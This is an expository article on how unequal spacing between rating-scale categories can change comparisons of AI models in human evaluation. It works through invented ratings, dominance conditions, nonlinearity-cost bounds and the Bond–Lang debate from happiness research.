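# Rating-scale nonlinearity and relative effect sizes in human evaluation of AI models

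## What a rating scale measures and what a comparison of averages assumes

A rating scale is an ordered list of options, such as the numbers 1 to 5 or the words "poor" to "excellent", from which a person picks one to record how much of some property a thing has. Researchers use rating scales to have people judge how helpful, fluent or harmful an AI model's outputs are. They usually convert each option to a whole number, average the numbers for each model and compare the averages. This assumes that every step on the scale is the same size, but raters may treat the move from 3 to 4 as a small improvement and reserve 5 for answers they find exceptional. Scale nonlinearity means that the steps differ in size, and it distorts some comparisons between models much more than others.

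Ratings of this kind are common in research on language models. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers on long-form text generation that used human judges, drawn from computational-linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Likert scales, whose options usually run from disagreement to agreement, appeared in 22% of the papers and numeric scales in 21%. Other papers asked for yes-or-no judgments (26%) or a choice between two outputs (22%). *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text* (van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues, 2019) found that the 5-point scale was the most popular format in text-generation papers from 2018.

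### A worked comparison

Suppose raters score answers for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5, with 100 answers each from a baseline model and two variants, B and C. The invented counts below show how many answers received each score.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 20 | 35 | 30 | 5 | 3.0 |
| Variant B | 10 | 20 | 5 | 60 | 5 | 3.3 |
| Variant C | 10 | 20 | 35 | 10 | 25 | 3.2 |

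A write-up of this evaluation would give the averages and the gains over the baseline, 0.3 points for B and 0.2 for C. It might add that B improved by 10% and C by about 7%, or that B improved 1.5 times as much as C. The 1.5 is a gain ratio, which is one variant's improvement over a baseline divided by another variant's improvement over the same baseline.

Each of the five options is a rating category, and a category gap is the difference in quality that raters mean by two neighbouring categories. Compared with the baseline, B has 30 fewer 3s and 30 more 4s, so its whole gain comes from the gap between 3 and 4. C has 20 fewer 4s and 20 more 5s, so its whole gain comes from the gap between 4 and 5. The gain ratio is therefore 1.5 times the first gap divided by the second, which equals 1.5 only if the two gaps are equal.

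Rescoring makes the dependence visible. To rescore is to give the categories new numbers that keep their order but change the gaps.

| Numbers for the five categories | Baseline | B | C | Gain of B | Gain of C | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3.00 | 3.30 | 3.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 3.8, 5 | 2.94 | 3.18 | 3.18 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 3.5, 5 | 2.85 | 3.00 | 3.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.5 |

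With every rating unchanged, moving one category's number by 0.2 eliminates B's lead over C, and moving it by 0.5 puts C ahead. Both variants stay above the baseline in every row, and would under any rescoring that keeps the categories in order, because their ratings differ from the baseline's only by moves to higher categories. The order of B and C can change because B has more ratings above 3 but C has more above 4.

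### Scale types and latent quality

The terms for this problem come from the psychologist S. S. Stevens, who sorted scales into nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). Williams (2021), in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses*, explains these types by which changes of numbering would lose no information. A nominal scale only names kinds, so any distinct labels will do.

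An ordinal scale puts categories in a known order, but the distances between them are unknown. Any numbers that keep the order record the ratings equally well, so all three rows of the rescoring table are legitimate. On an interval scale, equal numerical steps stand for equal differences in the thing rated. Only the starting point and the unit can change, as between Celsius and Fahrenheit, so any new numbering must have the form *a* + *b* × old number, with *b* positive. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a real zero, so only the unit can change.

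Williams's example of an interval scale is a mercury thermometer. Someone can hold a ruler against the tube and find that the mercury rises twice as far between freezer and fridge as between fridge and living room. If mercury expands evenly, the first temperature difference is twice the second. Raters have no comparable way to measure the distance between rating categories. A rater who gives one answer a 3 and another a 4 has put them in order, but the ratings don't show how far apart the answers are.

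Many statistical treatments assume that a continuous quantity lies behind the rating. Call it latent quality: the unobserved amount of helpfulness, fluency or harm that a rating is supposed to report. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, illustrate the idea with a six-point fluency scale. The rater perceives some latent fluency and sorts it into whichever category covers that range. In their illustration every text with a latent fluency below −1.8, on a scale whose average is 0 and whose standard deviation is 1, lands in "very disfluent". In symbols, a rater picks category *k* when

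τₖ₋₁ < *q* ≤ τₖ

where *q* is latent quality and the τ values are the cutpoints between categories. Five categories need four cutpoints, and nothing forces the cutpoints to lie at even distances. Syiem and Velloso (2026), in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, give the case of users who move easily from "moderate" to "high" but reserve "very high" for exceptional systems.

Latent quality may not exist as the single quantity that the model requires. Williams points out that people with different intelligence-test scores may differ in which facts and strategies they have, not simply in how much they have of one thing. The same doubt seems to apply to helpfulness, since one answer can be helpful because it is correct and another because it is clear.

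The scale type settles which statements the ratings can support.

| Statement | Ordinal scale | Interval scale | Ratio scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| This output is better than that one | yes | yes | yes |
| B's average is higher than C's | only if every rescoring agrees | yes | yes |
| B's average is 0.3 points higher than the baseline's | no | yes, in the scale's own unit | yes, in the scale's own unit |
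| B gained 1.5 times as much as C | not in general | yes | yes |
| B improved by 10% | no | no | yes |

The interval column follows from the formula for a new numbering. Adding *a* shifts all averages equally, so their differences stay the same. Multiplying by *b* multiplies every difference by *b*, which cancels in the ratio of two differences. A percentage improvement divides a difference by the baseline average, so *a* does not cancel. If the evaluators had numbered the same five categories from 0 to 4, the baseline would average 2.0 and B 2.3, and B's improvement would be 15% instead of 10%. The gain ratio would still be 1.5. The zero is more plausibly a real one on a harm scale that starts at 0 for "harmless", but a percentage fall in harm on that scale still depends on the gaps between categories.

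### Other ways an average rating can mislead

Unequal gaps are easy to confuse with three other problems.

- When all raters share the same unequal gaps, hiring more of them does not help, because each new rater repeats the distortion. This is the problem in the worked comparison.
- Raters may use the scale differently from one another. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, imagine a scale from 0 to 100 on which one person scores between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100.
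- The use of a scale may shift with the set of items on show. If raters judge each answer against its neighbours, a 4 in a batch of weak answers stands for less quality than a 4 in a batch of strong ones.
- A category hides differences inside it. A rater who rounds up gives a 4 both to an answer worth 3.1 and to one worth 3.9. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that this loss can reverse the order of two systems even when all gaps are equal, though only if their true averages lie less than one category apart.

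The last of these matters in practice because a new model is often only slightly better than the old one. Standardising each rater's scores, a common way to correct for differences between raters, does not correct for unequal gaps between points on the scale. It shifts and stretches all of a rater's scores evenly, so the gaps keep their relative sizes.

### How often analysts assume equal steps

*The use of rating and Likert scales in Natural Language Generation* (Amidei, Piwek and Willis, 2019) gives the most direct count of how often studies of generated text treat rating categories as equally spaced. It covers 135 papers from ten years of specialist conferences, 85 of which used a rating scale or a Likert scale. Of the 37 papers with Likert scales, 31 treated the categories as equally spaced, and one of those 31 justified doing so. (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite this result as 31 of 38,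 but the original table has 37.) Of the 48 papers with other rating scales, 37 did the same and two justified it. In total, 68 of the 85 papers treated the categories as equally spaced, and three gave a justification. Amidei and colleagues inferred each paper's position from the statistics it reported, so the count doesn't show what researchers believed about their scales.

Those papers predate the current generation of language models. Mei and colleagues cover that generation but don't report how many papers assume equal steps. They found that only 9% of the papers they reviewed reported statistical metrics, which suggests that few authors addressed this assumption.

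The best recent count comes from a neighbouring field, the study of how people use computers. Syiem and Velloso drew a random sample of papers from that field's main conference in 2024 and kept the 94 that analysed ordinal data. Of the 527 statistical tests whose type they could classify, 319 assumed known distances between categories. Nearly half of those (154) were "non-parametric" tests, which researchers often choose to avoid strong assumptions. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, for example, ranks the differences between paired scores, but subtracting one score from another already treats the steps between categories as comparable. Participants in these studies mostly rated their own experience of a system, so the figures describe researchers' habits and cannot be used as a count of AI evaluations.

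Linguists also tend to score rating categories in equal steps. Sönning (2025), in *Custom scoring systems in ordinal data analysis*, reports on a review that screened 4,441 publications from 16 linguistics journals between 2012 and 2022, most of which contain no ratings to analyse. Sönning found only one paper that used unequally spaced scores. In that paper, Serge Sharoff had raters say how far a text belonged to a genre and scored the four options 0, 0.5, 1 and 2, so the step up to "strongly or very much so" counted twice as much as each of the others. A related survey of the same years, Sönning, Krug and colleagues (2024), in *Latent-variable modeling of ordinal outcomes in language data analysis*, identified 158 analyses of ordinal outcomes. Of these, 121 (77%) averaged numerical scores or fitted ordinary regressions to them, and all but one of the 121 used equal steps.

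Authors who defend treating ratings as continuous tend to do so briefly. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2025) treats 1 to 5 ratings as continuous on the grounds that this is appropriate for scales with five or more points. Adding points reduces the detail lost within each category, but it does not make the gaps between categories equal.

### The dispute over averaging

Stevens concluded from the scale types that analysts should use only statistics whose results stay the same under every numbering the scale allows, so they may report a median but not a mean for ordinal ratings. Williams illustrates this with four imaginary people, two of whom own pets, who rate their satisfaction with life in four categories. When the categories are numbered 1 to 4, the average ratings of owners and non-owners differ by 2, and a *t*-test, the standard test for a difference between two averages,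 finds no significant difference (*p* = .106). When the categories are numbered 0, 1, 1000 and 1002, the *t*-test finds a highly significant difference (*p* < .001) in the same answers. The Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the order of the answers, gives *p* = .33 both times.

Statisticians have attacked the rule for decades. In 1993, Velleman and Wilkinson complained in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that designers of statistical software were building Stevens's types into their packages without answering the original criticisms. Williams reviews several of these criticisms, including that a researcher may not care whether a result would survive a numbering nobody would propose, such as 0, 1, 1000, 1002. This is a fair objection to Stevens's rule in its full generality, but it is a much weaker defense of the gain ratio in the worked comparison. That ratio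 fell from 1.5 to 1.0 when a single category moved from 4 to 3.8, which is a reasonable number to propose.

Another criticism is that Stevens was inconsistent. He counted almost any assignment of numbers as measurement, but then strictly prohibited using certain statistics on those numbers. He also allowed that averaging ordinal data had a "pragmatic sanction", since "in numerous instances it leads to fruitful results". A more technical objection is that *t*-tests and regressions make assumptions about how errors are distributed but not about the type of scale. Williams accepts this but adds that ordinal data can violate the assumptions about errors too. If a scale stops at 5, raters can only give a 5 to answers that deserve more, and the resulting error is larger for better models.

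Defenders of averaging also argue that significance tests work well on rating data in practice. *Crowd-sourcing NLG Data* (2016), a text-generation study that reports mean ratings, quotes the methodologist Geoff Norman's assurance that researchers may use such statistics "with no fear of coming to the wrong conclusion". *The reliability of parametric methods in the case of rating scales* found in simulations that tests that assume a normal distribution still worked on rating data that lacked one, with a modest loss of power to detect real differences. This is good evidence about significance tests, but it has little bearing on a gain ratio, which can be wrong even when the sample is so large that chance plays no part.

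Part of the dispute is over what counts as a scale. Rensis Likert's scale was a set of related questions whose answers the analyst adds up, and some defenders hold that these totals have equal steps even if the single answers do not. Williams replies that adding answers may bring their distribution closer to a normal curve but gives no way to compare differences. This defence seldom applies to AI evaluations anyway. Only one of the papers in the survey by Amidei and colleagues summed its items as Likert intended, and Syiem and Velloso report broad agreement, despite the wider dispute, that analysts should not treat a single item as if its steps were equal.

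Williams advises dropping the blanket prohibition and asking whether the assumptions behind a particular inference are plausible. For the claim that B improved 1.5 times as much as C, the assumption to check is that raters see the gap from 3 to 4 as equal to the gap from 4 to 5.

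## When the sign of a comparison is fixed and when it can reverse

In the worked comparison above, rescoring could change the order of the two variants but could not put the baseline ahead of either. Anyone with the rating counts can check whether rescoring could reverse a given comparison.

### The average as a sum over steps

The check uses each model's exceedance share at a category, which is the share of its ratings above that category. The invented percentages below describe a baseline, A, and two new variants, B and C.

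| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average | Above 1 | Above 2 | Above 3 | Above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 20 | 30 | 25 | 10 | 2.95 | 85 | 65 | 35 | 10 |
| B | 5 | 18 | 36 | 29 | 12 | 3.25 | 95 | 77 | 41 | 12 |
| C | 13 | 18 | 26 | 27 | 16 | 3.15 | 87 | 69 | 43 | 16 |

It helps to picture each rating as a climb from the lowest category. A rating of 4 climbs three steps: from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4. The share of a model's ratings that climb the step out of category *k* is its exceedance share at *k*. The average is therefore the number given to the lowest category, plus each gap multiplied by the share of ratings that climb it:

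average = *x*₁ + Σ *g*ₖ*E*ₖ

Here *x*₁ is the number for the lowest category, *g*ₖ is the gap between categories *k* and *k* + 1, and *E*ₖ is the exceedance share at *k*. With *K* categories, the sum has *K* − 1 terms. If every gap is 1, the formula gives 1 + 0.95 + 0.77 + 0.41 + 0.12 = 3.25 for B.

When one model's average is subtracted from another's, *x*₁ cancels:

difference in averages = Σ *g*ₖ*D*ₖ

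where *D*ₖ is the difference between the two exceedance shares at *k*. Rescoring changes the gaps but leaves every *D*ₖ alone, because the *D*ₖ depend only on how many ratings fall in each category.

| Comparison | Step 1 to 2 | Step 2 to 3 | Step 3 to 4 | Step 4 to 5 | Difference in averages, equal gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B minus A | +0.10 | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.02 | +0.30 |
| C minus A | +0.02 | +0.04 | +0.08 | +0.06 | +0.20 |
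| B minus C | +0.08 | +0.08 | −0.02 | −0.04 | +0.10 |

### Dominance

One model dominates another when its exceedance share is at least as high at every category and higher at one or more. In that case, no term in the sum is negative and at least one is positive, so the dominant model has the higher average for any positive gaps. B and C both dominate A, so no rescoring with positive gaps can put A ahead of either.

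Neither B nor C dominates the other, because B leads on the two lower steps and C on the two upper ones. The result therefore depends on how much the upper steps count. If the ratings are scored 1, 1.5, 2, 3.5 and 5, B averages 2.655 and C averages 2.665. For any pair whose *D*ₖ differ in sign, the result can be reversed by sufficiently widening the gap at a step where the trailing model leads. Widening the lower gaps here only increases B's lead.

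*How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (Kaiser and Vendrik, 2020) proves a more general version for surveys in which people rate their own happiness, with any explanatory variable, such as income. Renumbering the categories cannot change the sign of the variable's effect on the average rating if and only if its effects on the cumulative shares (the shares of ratings at or below each category) all have the same sign. The proof doesn't depend on the ratings being about happiness, so it also applies to ratings of AI outputs, with the model that wrote the output as the explanatory variable.

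The general version matters when evaluators adjust for prompt difficulty or rater strictness. For each rating category except the highest, they can run a regression whose outcome is 1 if the rating is at or below that category and 0 otherwise, then check whether the coefficient on the AI model has the same sign in every regression. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, show that this also works for regressions that compare ratings within the same person, which suits evaluations where every rater judges both models.

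Kaiser and Vendrik attribute reversals to variables that have opposite effects in different parts of the scale. Their example is the Easterlin paradox, the finding that long-run growth in national income has not raised average happiness. Americans in the General Social Survey described themselves as "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy". As income per person rose between 1973 and 2006, the share in the lowest category fell, and the share in the highest fell by about twice as much. If the categories are numbered 1, 2 and 3, average happiness fell slightly. It rose if the gap between "not too happy" and "pretty happy" is more than 2.11 times the gap between "pretty happy" and "very happy".

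C differs from B in the opposite way. It has more ratings at both ends of the scale, with 13% against B's 5% in the lowest category and 16% against 12% in the highest. This is useful to know because a developer may care more about the extra failures than the extra successes, or the reverse. Kaiser and Vendrik suggest adding control variables and interactions to find the source of opposite effects. For B and C, an evaluator could split the ratings by type of prompt and see whether C does very well on some types and badly on others.

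Sampling error can also change the signs of the *D*ₖ. If the percentages for B and C came from 100 ratings each, the standard error of the difference at the top step would be about 0.05, which is larger than the difference of 0.04, so B might well dominate C in a larger sample. With 10,000 ratings each, the standard error would be about 0.005, and the crossing would be beyond reasonable doubt. Kaiser and Vendrik similarly found that renumbering the happiness data could remove the evidence that happiness fell, but could not produce significant evidence that it rose. Even with the most extreme numbering, which merged the top two categories, the positive effect of income had a *p*-value of 0.13.

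### How unequal the gaps must be

A possible reversal is a serious concern only if it takes gaps that raters might plausibly have in mind. Kaiser and Lepinteur measure the departure from equal gaps with a nonlinearity cost, which they write as *C* (unrelated to variant C). They first divide every gap by the length of the scale, so that the gaps sum to 1, and then compute

cost = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ largest standard deviation they could have

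The value is largest when a single gap takes up the whole scale, where it equals √(*K* − 2) ÷ (*K* − 1), or about 0.43 for five categories. The first three rows below are the numberings from the first worked comparison.

| Numbers for the five categories | Gaps as shares of the scale | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3, 3.8, 5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.08 |
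| 1, 2, 3, 3.5, 5 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.125, 0.375 | 0.20 |
| 1, 1.27, 1.8, 2.87, 5 (each gap double the one below) | 0.07, 0.13, 0.27, 0.53 | 0.41 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 5 (the limiting case) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |

Kaiser and Lepinteur set five conditions for a measure of this kind:

- It is 0 when all gaps are equal and 1 when one gap takes up the whole scale.
- Swapping the positions of two gaps does not change it, so a narrow gap costs the same at the bottom of the scale as at the top.
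- Moving length from a smaller gap to a larger one always raises it.
- It changes smoothly, so nearly identical gaps have nearly identical costs.
- Each gap contributes separately, and the measure depends only on the sum of those contributions.

More than one measure satisfies these conditions. Kaiser and Lepinteur chose the standard deviation partly because it is easy to interpret. A cost of 0.1, for example, is the cost of a mixture of 10% single-jump scale and 90% equal gaps. The variance also satisfies the conditions, but it squares every cost, so a set of gaps with a cost of 0.26 under the standard deviation has a cost of about 0.07 under the variance. A threshold for a "plausible" cost therefore applies only to the measure it came from.

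The least cost of a reversal follows in a few lines. Write each gap as its equal share plus a deviation, *g*ₖ = 1/(*K* − 1) + *d*ₖ, where the deviations sum to zero. The two averages tie when Σ *g*ₖ*D*ₖ = 0, which rearranges to

Σ *d*ₖ(*D*ₖ − mean *D*) = −mean *D*

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the square of a sum of products is never larger than the product of the two sums of squares. Applied here, it gives

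(mean *D*)² ≤ Σ *d*ₖ² × (*K* − 1) Var *D*

where Var *D* is the variance of the *D*ₖ. The squared cost equals Σ *d*ₖ² × (*K* − 1)/(*K* − 2), so

least cost = |mean *D*| ÷ √((*K* − 2) Var *D*)

The gaps reach this minimum when each deviation is proportional to *D*ₖ − mean *D*, with a constant of proportionality opposite in sign to the lead. The smallest change that removes the lead therefore narrows the steps on which the leading model does best and widens those on which it does worst. Any further change in the same direction puts the trailing model ahead.

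For B against C, the mean of the *D*ₖ is 0.025 and their variance is 0.003075, so the least cost is 0.025 ÷ √(3 × 0.003075), or 0.26. At that cost, the numbering is about 1, 1.55, 2.11, 3.47 and 5, and B and C tie with an average of 2.69, while A averages 2.46. If each gap is instead a fixed multiple of the one below, a more regular pattern that Kaiser and Vendrik also consider, B and C tie when the multiple is about 1.58, at a slightly higher cost of 0.28.

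The size of a lead in points is a poor guide to how robust it is. In the first worked comparison, variant B also led variant C by 0.10 points, but the *D*ₖ (0, 0, +0.30 and −0.20) varied far more than those in the present example, and the smallest change needed to reverse the sign was only 0.08.

The formula needs two checks. First, the *D*ₖ must differ in sign. If they don't, one model dominates and no reversal exists, but the formula still returns a number. For example, differences of +0.01, +0.01, +0.01 and +0.20 give 0.40, but the solution includes a negative gap, which would number a 5 below a 4. Second, the gaps must be checked for negative values even when the signs differ. If any are negative, Kaiser and Lepinteur fix one or more gaps at zero, solve for the others, and search for the combination with the lowest cost.

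Reversing B's lead over C would take more unequal spacing between categories than Kaiser and Lepinteur measured for an 11-category life-satisfaction scale, where the average cost was about 0.17, though raters of AI outputs may space five categories differently. It also matters which gaps are wider, and the cost measure ignores this by design. If raters see a large difference between a 1 and a 2, B's lead is safer, however unequal their gaps are. Syiem and Velloso describe a habit of reserving the top category for exceptional systems, which favors C because it widens the step on which C has its largest lead.

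### Differences hidden inside a category

The sum over steps treats all ratings of 4 as equally good, so it cannot detect a reversal caused by rounding. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky give a short proof that such reversals exist.

They assume a rater who assesses each text on a continuous scale from 0 to 5 and then rounds up. Each text thus gains a rounding bonus of between 0 and 1, and

average rating = true average + average bonus

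Suppose model X is truly better than model Y. Y still gets the higher average rating if its average bonus exceeds X's by more than X's true lead. The difference in bonuses cannot exceed 1, so a true lead of one category or more cannot be reversed.

For example, suppose every answer from X is worth 3.9, while half of Y's answers are worth 3.1 and half 4.1. X's true average is 3.9 and Y's is 3.6. If raters round up to the next whole number, X gets a 4 every time and Y gets equal numbers of 4s and 5s, so Y has the higher average rating, 4.5 to 4.0. Y's ratings also dominate X's. Dominance in the ratings rules out a reversal by renumbering the categories, but it doesn't guarantee that the leading model has the higher true average.

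The example works because the answers are just above or just below a boundary. When a model's answers vary smoothly over several categories, high and low bonuses largely cancel. If their true values follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of at least half a category, the average bonus away from the ends of the scale is between 0.497 and 0.503. Rounding can then reverse the order of two such models only if their true averages are less than a hundredth of a category apart. The risk is greater when a model's answers are very similar to each other, or when many of them fall in the lowest or highest category.

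Kaiser and Lepinteur looked for this problem in survey data. They asked people in the UK to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10 and then mark on a slider where they stood within their chosen category. Regressions on the two measures gave nearly identical coefficients, and none of the differences was statistically significant. This is encouraging, but a scale with 11 categories loses less detail than one with five, and people rating their own lives may vary more smoothly than the outputs of one language model.

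Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend continuous scales, which remove most of the rounding but not the unequal spacing. A rater can still treat the distance from 80 to 90 on a slider as larger than that from 40 to 50. Kaiser and Lepinteur show that the sum over steps has an exact counterpart for continuous ratings. The sign of a comparison is fixed only if one model's exceedance share is at least as high as the other's at every point on the slider.

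### Bond and Lang's argument

In *The sad truth about happiness scales*, the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang (2019) take the problem of hidden differences much further by asking what ordered categories can show about the average of the latent quantity itself. They allow any order-preserving rescaling of that quantity, including inside the categories, and conclude that the data almost never show which of two groups has the higher average.

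Without assumptions about how the latent quantity is distributed, the sign of a comparison is fixed only under strict requirements. Bond and Lang (2018) give them for a three-category scale in the empirical companion to that article. The leading group must have no responses in the lowest category, the trailing group must have none in the highest, and the leading group's share in the highest category must be at least as large as the trailing group's share in the middle. Otherwise the leading group's worst members could be bad enough, or the trailing group's best members good enough, to reverse the order of the averages. None of the nine areas of happiness research they examined met these requirements. Evaluations of AI models would rarely meet them either, since most models have at least a few outputs at each end of the scale.

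Researchers usually get around this by assuming that the latent quantity follows a normal curve in each group. Bond and Lang show that this fixes the order of the averages only if the two curves have exactly the same spread. Suppose model X has the higher mean latent quality and model Y has the lower mean but the larger variance. Replace latent quality *q* with exp(*cq*), where *c* is a positive constant. The order of individual outputs stays the same, but differences at the top of the scale grow relative to those at the bottom. For a normal curve with mean μ and variance σ², the average after rescaling is

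exp(*c*μ + *c*²σ²/2)

The variance enters with *c*² and the mean only with *c*, so a large enough *c* lets the variance decide. Y overtakes X once

*c* > 2(μ_X − μ_Y) ÷ (σ²_Y − σ²_X)

If the model with the lower mean has the smaller variance instead, the mirror-image rescaling −exp(−*cq*) can reverse the sign of the comparison by stretching the bottom of the scale. The sign is fixed only if the variances are equal and, as Bond and Lang point out, a statistical test may fail to reject equality but can never confirm it.

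How extreme the rescaling has to be depends on the difference in spread. In the table below, X has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 1, and Y has a mean of 0.

| Standard deviation of Y | Value of *c* at which Y overtakes X | Size of one unit of latent quality relative to the unit below it | Point above which Y has the larger share of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 6.7 times | 2 standard deviations above the mean |
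| 1.01 | 19.9 | about 440 million times | 20 standard deviations above the mean |

The reversal in the second row is mathematically possible, but it requires outputs so exceptional that no model will ever produce one. The reversal in the first row is harder to dismiss. Bond and Lang compare their rescalings with the distributions of income and wealth in the United States. On a latent scale with a standard deviation of 1, a *c* of 1.29 produces a distribution about as skewed as income, and a *c* of 1.68 produces one about as skewed as wealth. They argue that anyone willing to assume a normal curve has no good reason to reject curves like these. The threshold of 1.9 is somewhat higher than the figure for wealth.

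Bond and Lang also point out that people in happiness surveys rate themselves, so an apparent difference between groups may only reflect different standards for calling oneself happy. They tested whether groups shared a common standard wherever the data allowed, and rejected that hypothesis every time. Evaluators of AI models can mostly avoid this problem by having the same people rate every model, without showing them which model wrote which answer.

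### Replies to Bond and Lang

Kaiser and Vendrik answer that most of these reversals require raters to use the scale in ways that nobody does. On a 0 to 10 life-satisfaction scale, an exponential rescaling with *c* = 1 makes the step from 9 to 10 more than 8,000 times as large as the step from 0 to 1. This reply is weaker for scales with fewer categories. On a five-category scale, the same rescaling makes the top step only about 20 times as large as the bottom one, which is still hard to believe for helpfulness ratings, but much less so than a ratio of 8,000.

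With three categories, the Easterlin result changes sign once the upper step is about half as large as the lower one, and Kaiser and Vendrik accept that people may use the scale like this. But they disagree with Bond and Lang about whether the reversed result can become statistically significant. Bond and Lang reach significance at the 5% level with an exponent of −2.25. Kaiser and Vendrik use standard errors that allow for correlation between successive years and need an exponent of −4.34, which they consider much too extreme.

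Their second reply concerns reversals in cases where the ratings themselves show dominance. Suppose raters give a 5 to every answer with a latent quality above 1.5. In the first row of the table, X then gets a 5 for 9.7% of its answers and Y for 8.6%. X also leads at lower cutpoints of −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, so its ratings dominate Y's. Y has the larger share of answers only above thresholds higher than 2.2, which are inside the top category, where the ratings contain no information about either model. Y's advantage there causes the reversal and comes entirely from the assumption of a normal curve. Kaiser and Vendrik call such reversals "highly speculative".

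The argument depends on whether the latent quantity has limits. Kaiser and Vendrik find introspection inconclusive on whether happiness does, but argue that human biology and the finite number of people bound it in practice. An upper limit seems plausible for the helpfulness of an answer to a factual question, since a correct, complete and clear answer leaves little room for improvement. Harm is different because the top category of a 0 to 4 scale might include both advice that could injure one person and advice that could help to kill thousands. Two models with equal shares of 4s could then differ enormously in average harm, and dominance in the ratings would not reveal the difference.

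Another reply is to compare medians instead of means, as Chen, Oparina and colleagues (2019) do in *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes*. An order-preserving rescaling changes the middle output's score but not its position, so the model with the higher median still has the higher median afterwards. In the example of X and Y, X has the higher median for every value of *c*.

The median rating is often too coarse to separate AI models. In the three-model table, A, B and C all have a median of 3. Ranking the latent medians of models that share a median category requires a further assumption, such as that the latent distributions are normal. The median is also largely unaffected by rare extreme ratings, so a model that gives dangerous advice in 1% of its answers can have the same median harm rating as one that never does.

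A different response is to collect data on differences within each category. Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, propose using the time people take to answer. People tend to decide faster when their latent state is far from the boundary between two answers, so a quick "happy" suggests a happier person than a slow "happy" does. They tested this in an online survey by following the first question with a finer one. People who then chose the extreme answer, such as "very happy", had on average answered the first question faster. The relationship held when they compared answers from the same person, but it was weak for individual answers and explained less than 1% of the variation in response times.

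In large samples, even weak individual signals can be used to test an assumption about the whole distribution, such as the normality on which Bond and Lang's reversals depend. In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) work out in general which properties of a latent variable can be inferred from response times, and they list quality as a possible application. To adapt the method to AI outputs, evaluators would have to separate reading time from deciding time, because long answers take longer to rate whatever their quality.

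## Why the relative size of improvements is less stable than their sign

In the three-model table, B and C both dominate A, so each improves on A under any rescoring that keeps the categories in order. The relative size of the two improvements is much less stable. With equal gaps between categories, B gains 0.30 points over A and C gains 0.20, a ratio of 1.5. Other scorings that keep the same order can produce any ratio between one third and 5.

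### The lowest and highest possible gain ratio

Let *b*ₖ be the difference between B's and A's exceedance shares at category *k*, and *c*ₖ the difference between C's and A's. Each gain is the sum of these differences multiplied by the gaps, so

gain ratio = Σ *g*ₖ*b*ₖ ÷ Σ *g*ₖ*c*ₖ

Writing each *b*ₖ as *c*ₖ × (*b*ₖ ÷ *c*ₖ) turns this into a weighted average of the ratios at the single steps:

gain ratio = Σ *w*ₖ(*b*ₖ ÷ *c*ₖ), where *w*ₖ = *g*ₖ*c*ₖ ÷ Σ *g*ⱼ*c*ⱼ

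| | Step 1 to 2 | Step 2 to 3 | Step 3 to 4 | Step 4 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B minus A | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| C minus A | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Ratio at this step | 5 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Weight when gaps are equal | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The weights are positive and sum to 1, so the gain ratio lies between the lowest and highest single-step ratios. It approaches 5 if the gap between 1 and 2 takes up nearly the whole scale, and one third if the gap between 4 and 5 does. Kaiser and Vendrik derived these bounds for regression coefficients, so they also apply to adjusted comparisons.

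The formula also shows why signs are more stable than ratios. The sign of B's gain is fixed as long as every *b*ₖ is positive, however much the *b*ₖ differ. The gain ratio is fixed only if *b*ₖ ÷ *c*ₖ is the same at every step, so that B's improvement is a scaled copy of C's. Two variants will rarely meet that condition exactly, and they will miss it by a wide margin if one mainly improves bad answers and the other mainly improves good ones, as B and C do here.

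### How little spacing it takes to change the ratio

The extreme ratios need absurd spacing, so it is more useful to know which ratios are possible under mild departures from equal gaps. Kaiser and Lepinteur reduce this to the sign problem. For the gain ratio to equal some target ρ, the gaps must satisfy

Σ *g*ₖ(*b*ₖ − ρ*c*ₖ) = 0

This is the condition for a tie between two models, with *b*ₖ − ρ*c*ₖ in place of the difference between their exceedance shares. The earlier derivation therefore carries over unchanged and gives

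least cost = |mean *b* − ρ × mean *c*| ÷ √((*K* − 2) Var(*b* − ρ*c*))

For the three models, the mean of the *b*ₖ is 0.075 and the mean of the *c*ₖ is 0.05. With a target ratio of 2, the numerator is 0.025 and the variance is 0.005675, so the smallest degree of nonlinearity required is 0.025 ÷ √(3 × 0.005675), or 0.19. Solving for ρ at a given degree of nonlinearity gives the range of ratios it allows.

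| Highest cost allowed | Lowest gain ratio | Highest gain ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.10 | 1.29 | 1.74 |
| 0.20 | 1.10 | 2.03 |
| no limit | 0.33 | 5.00 |

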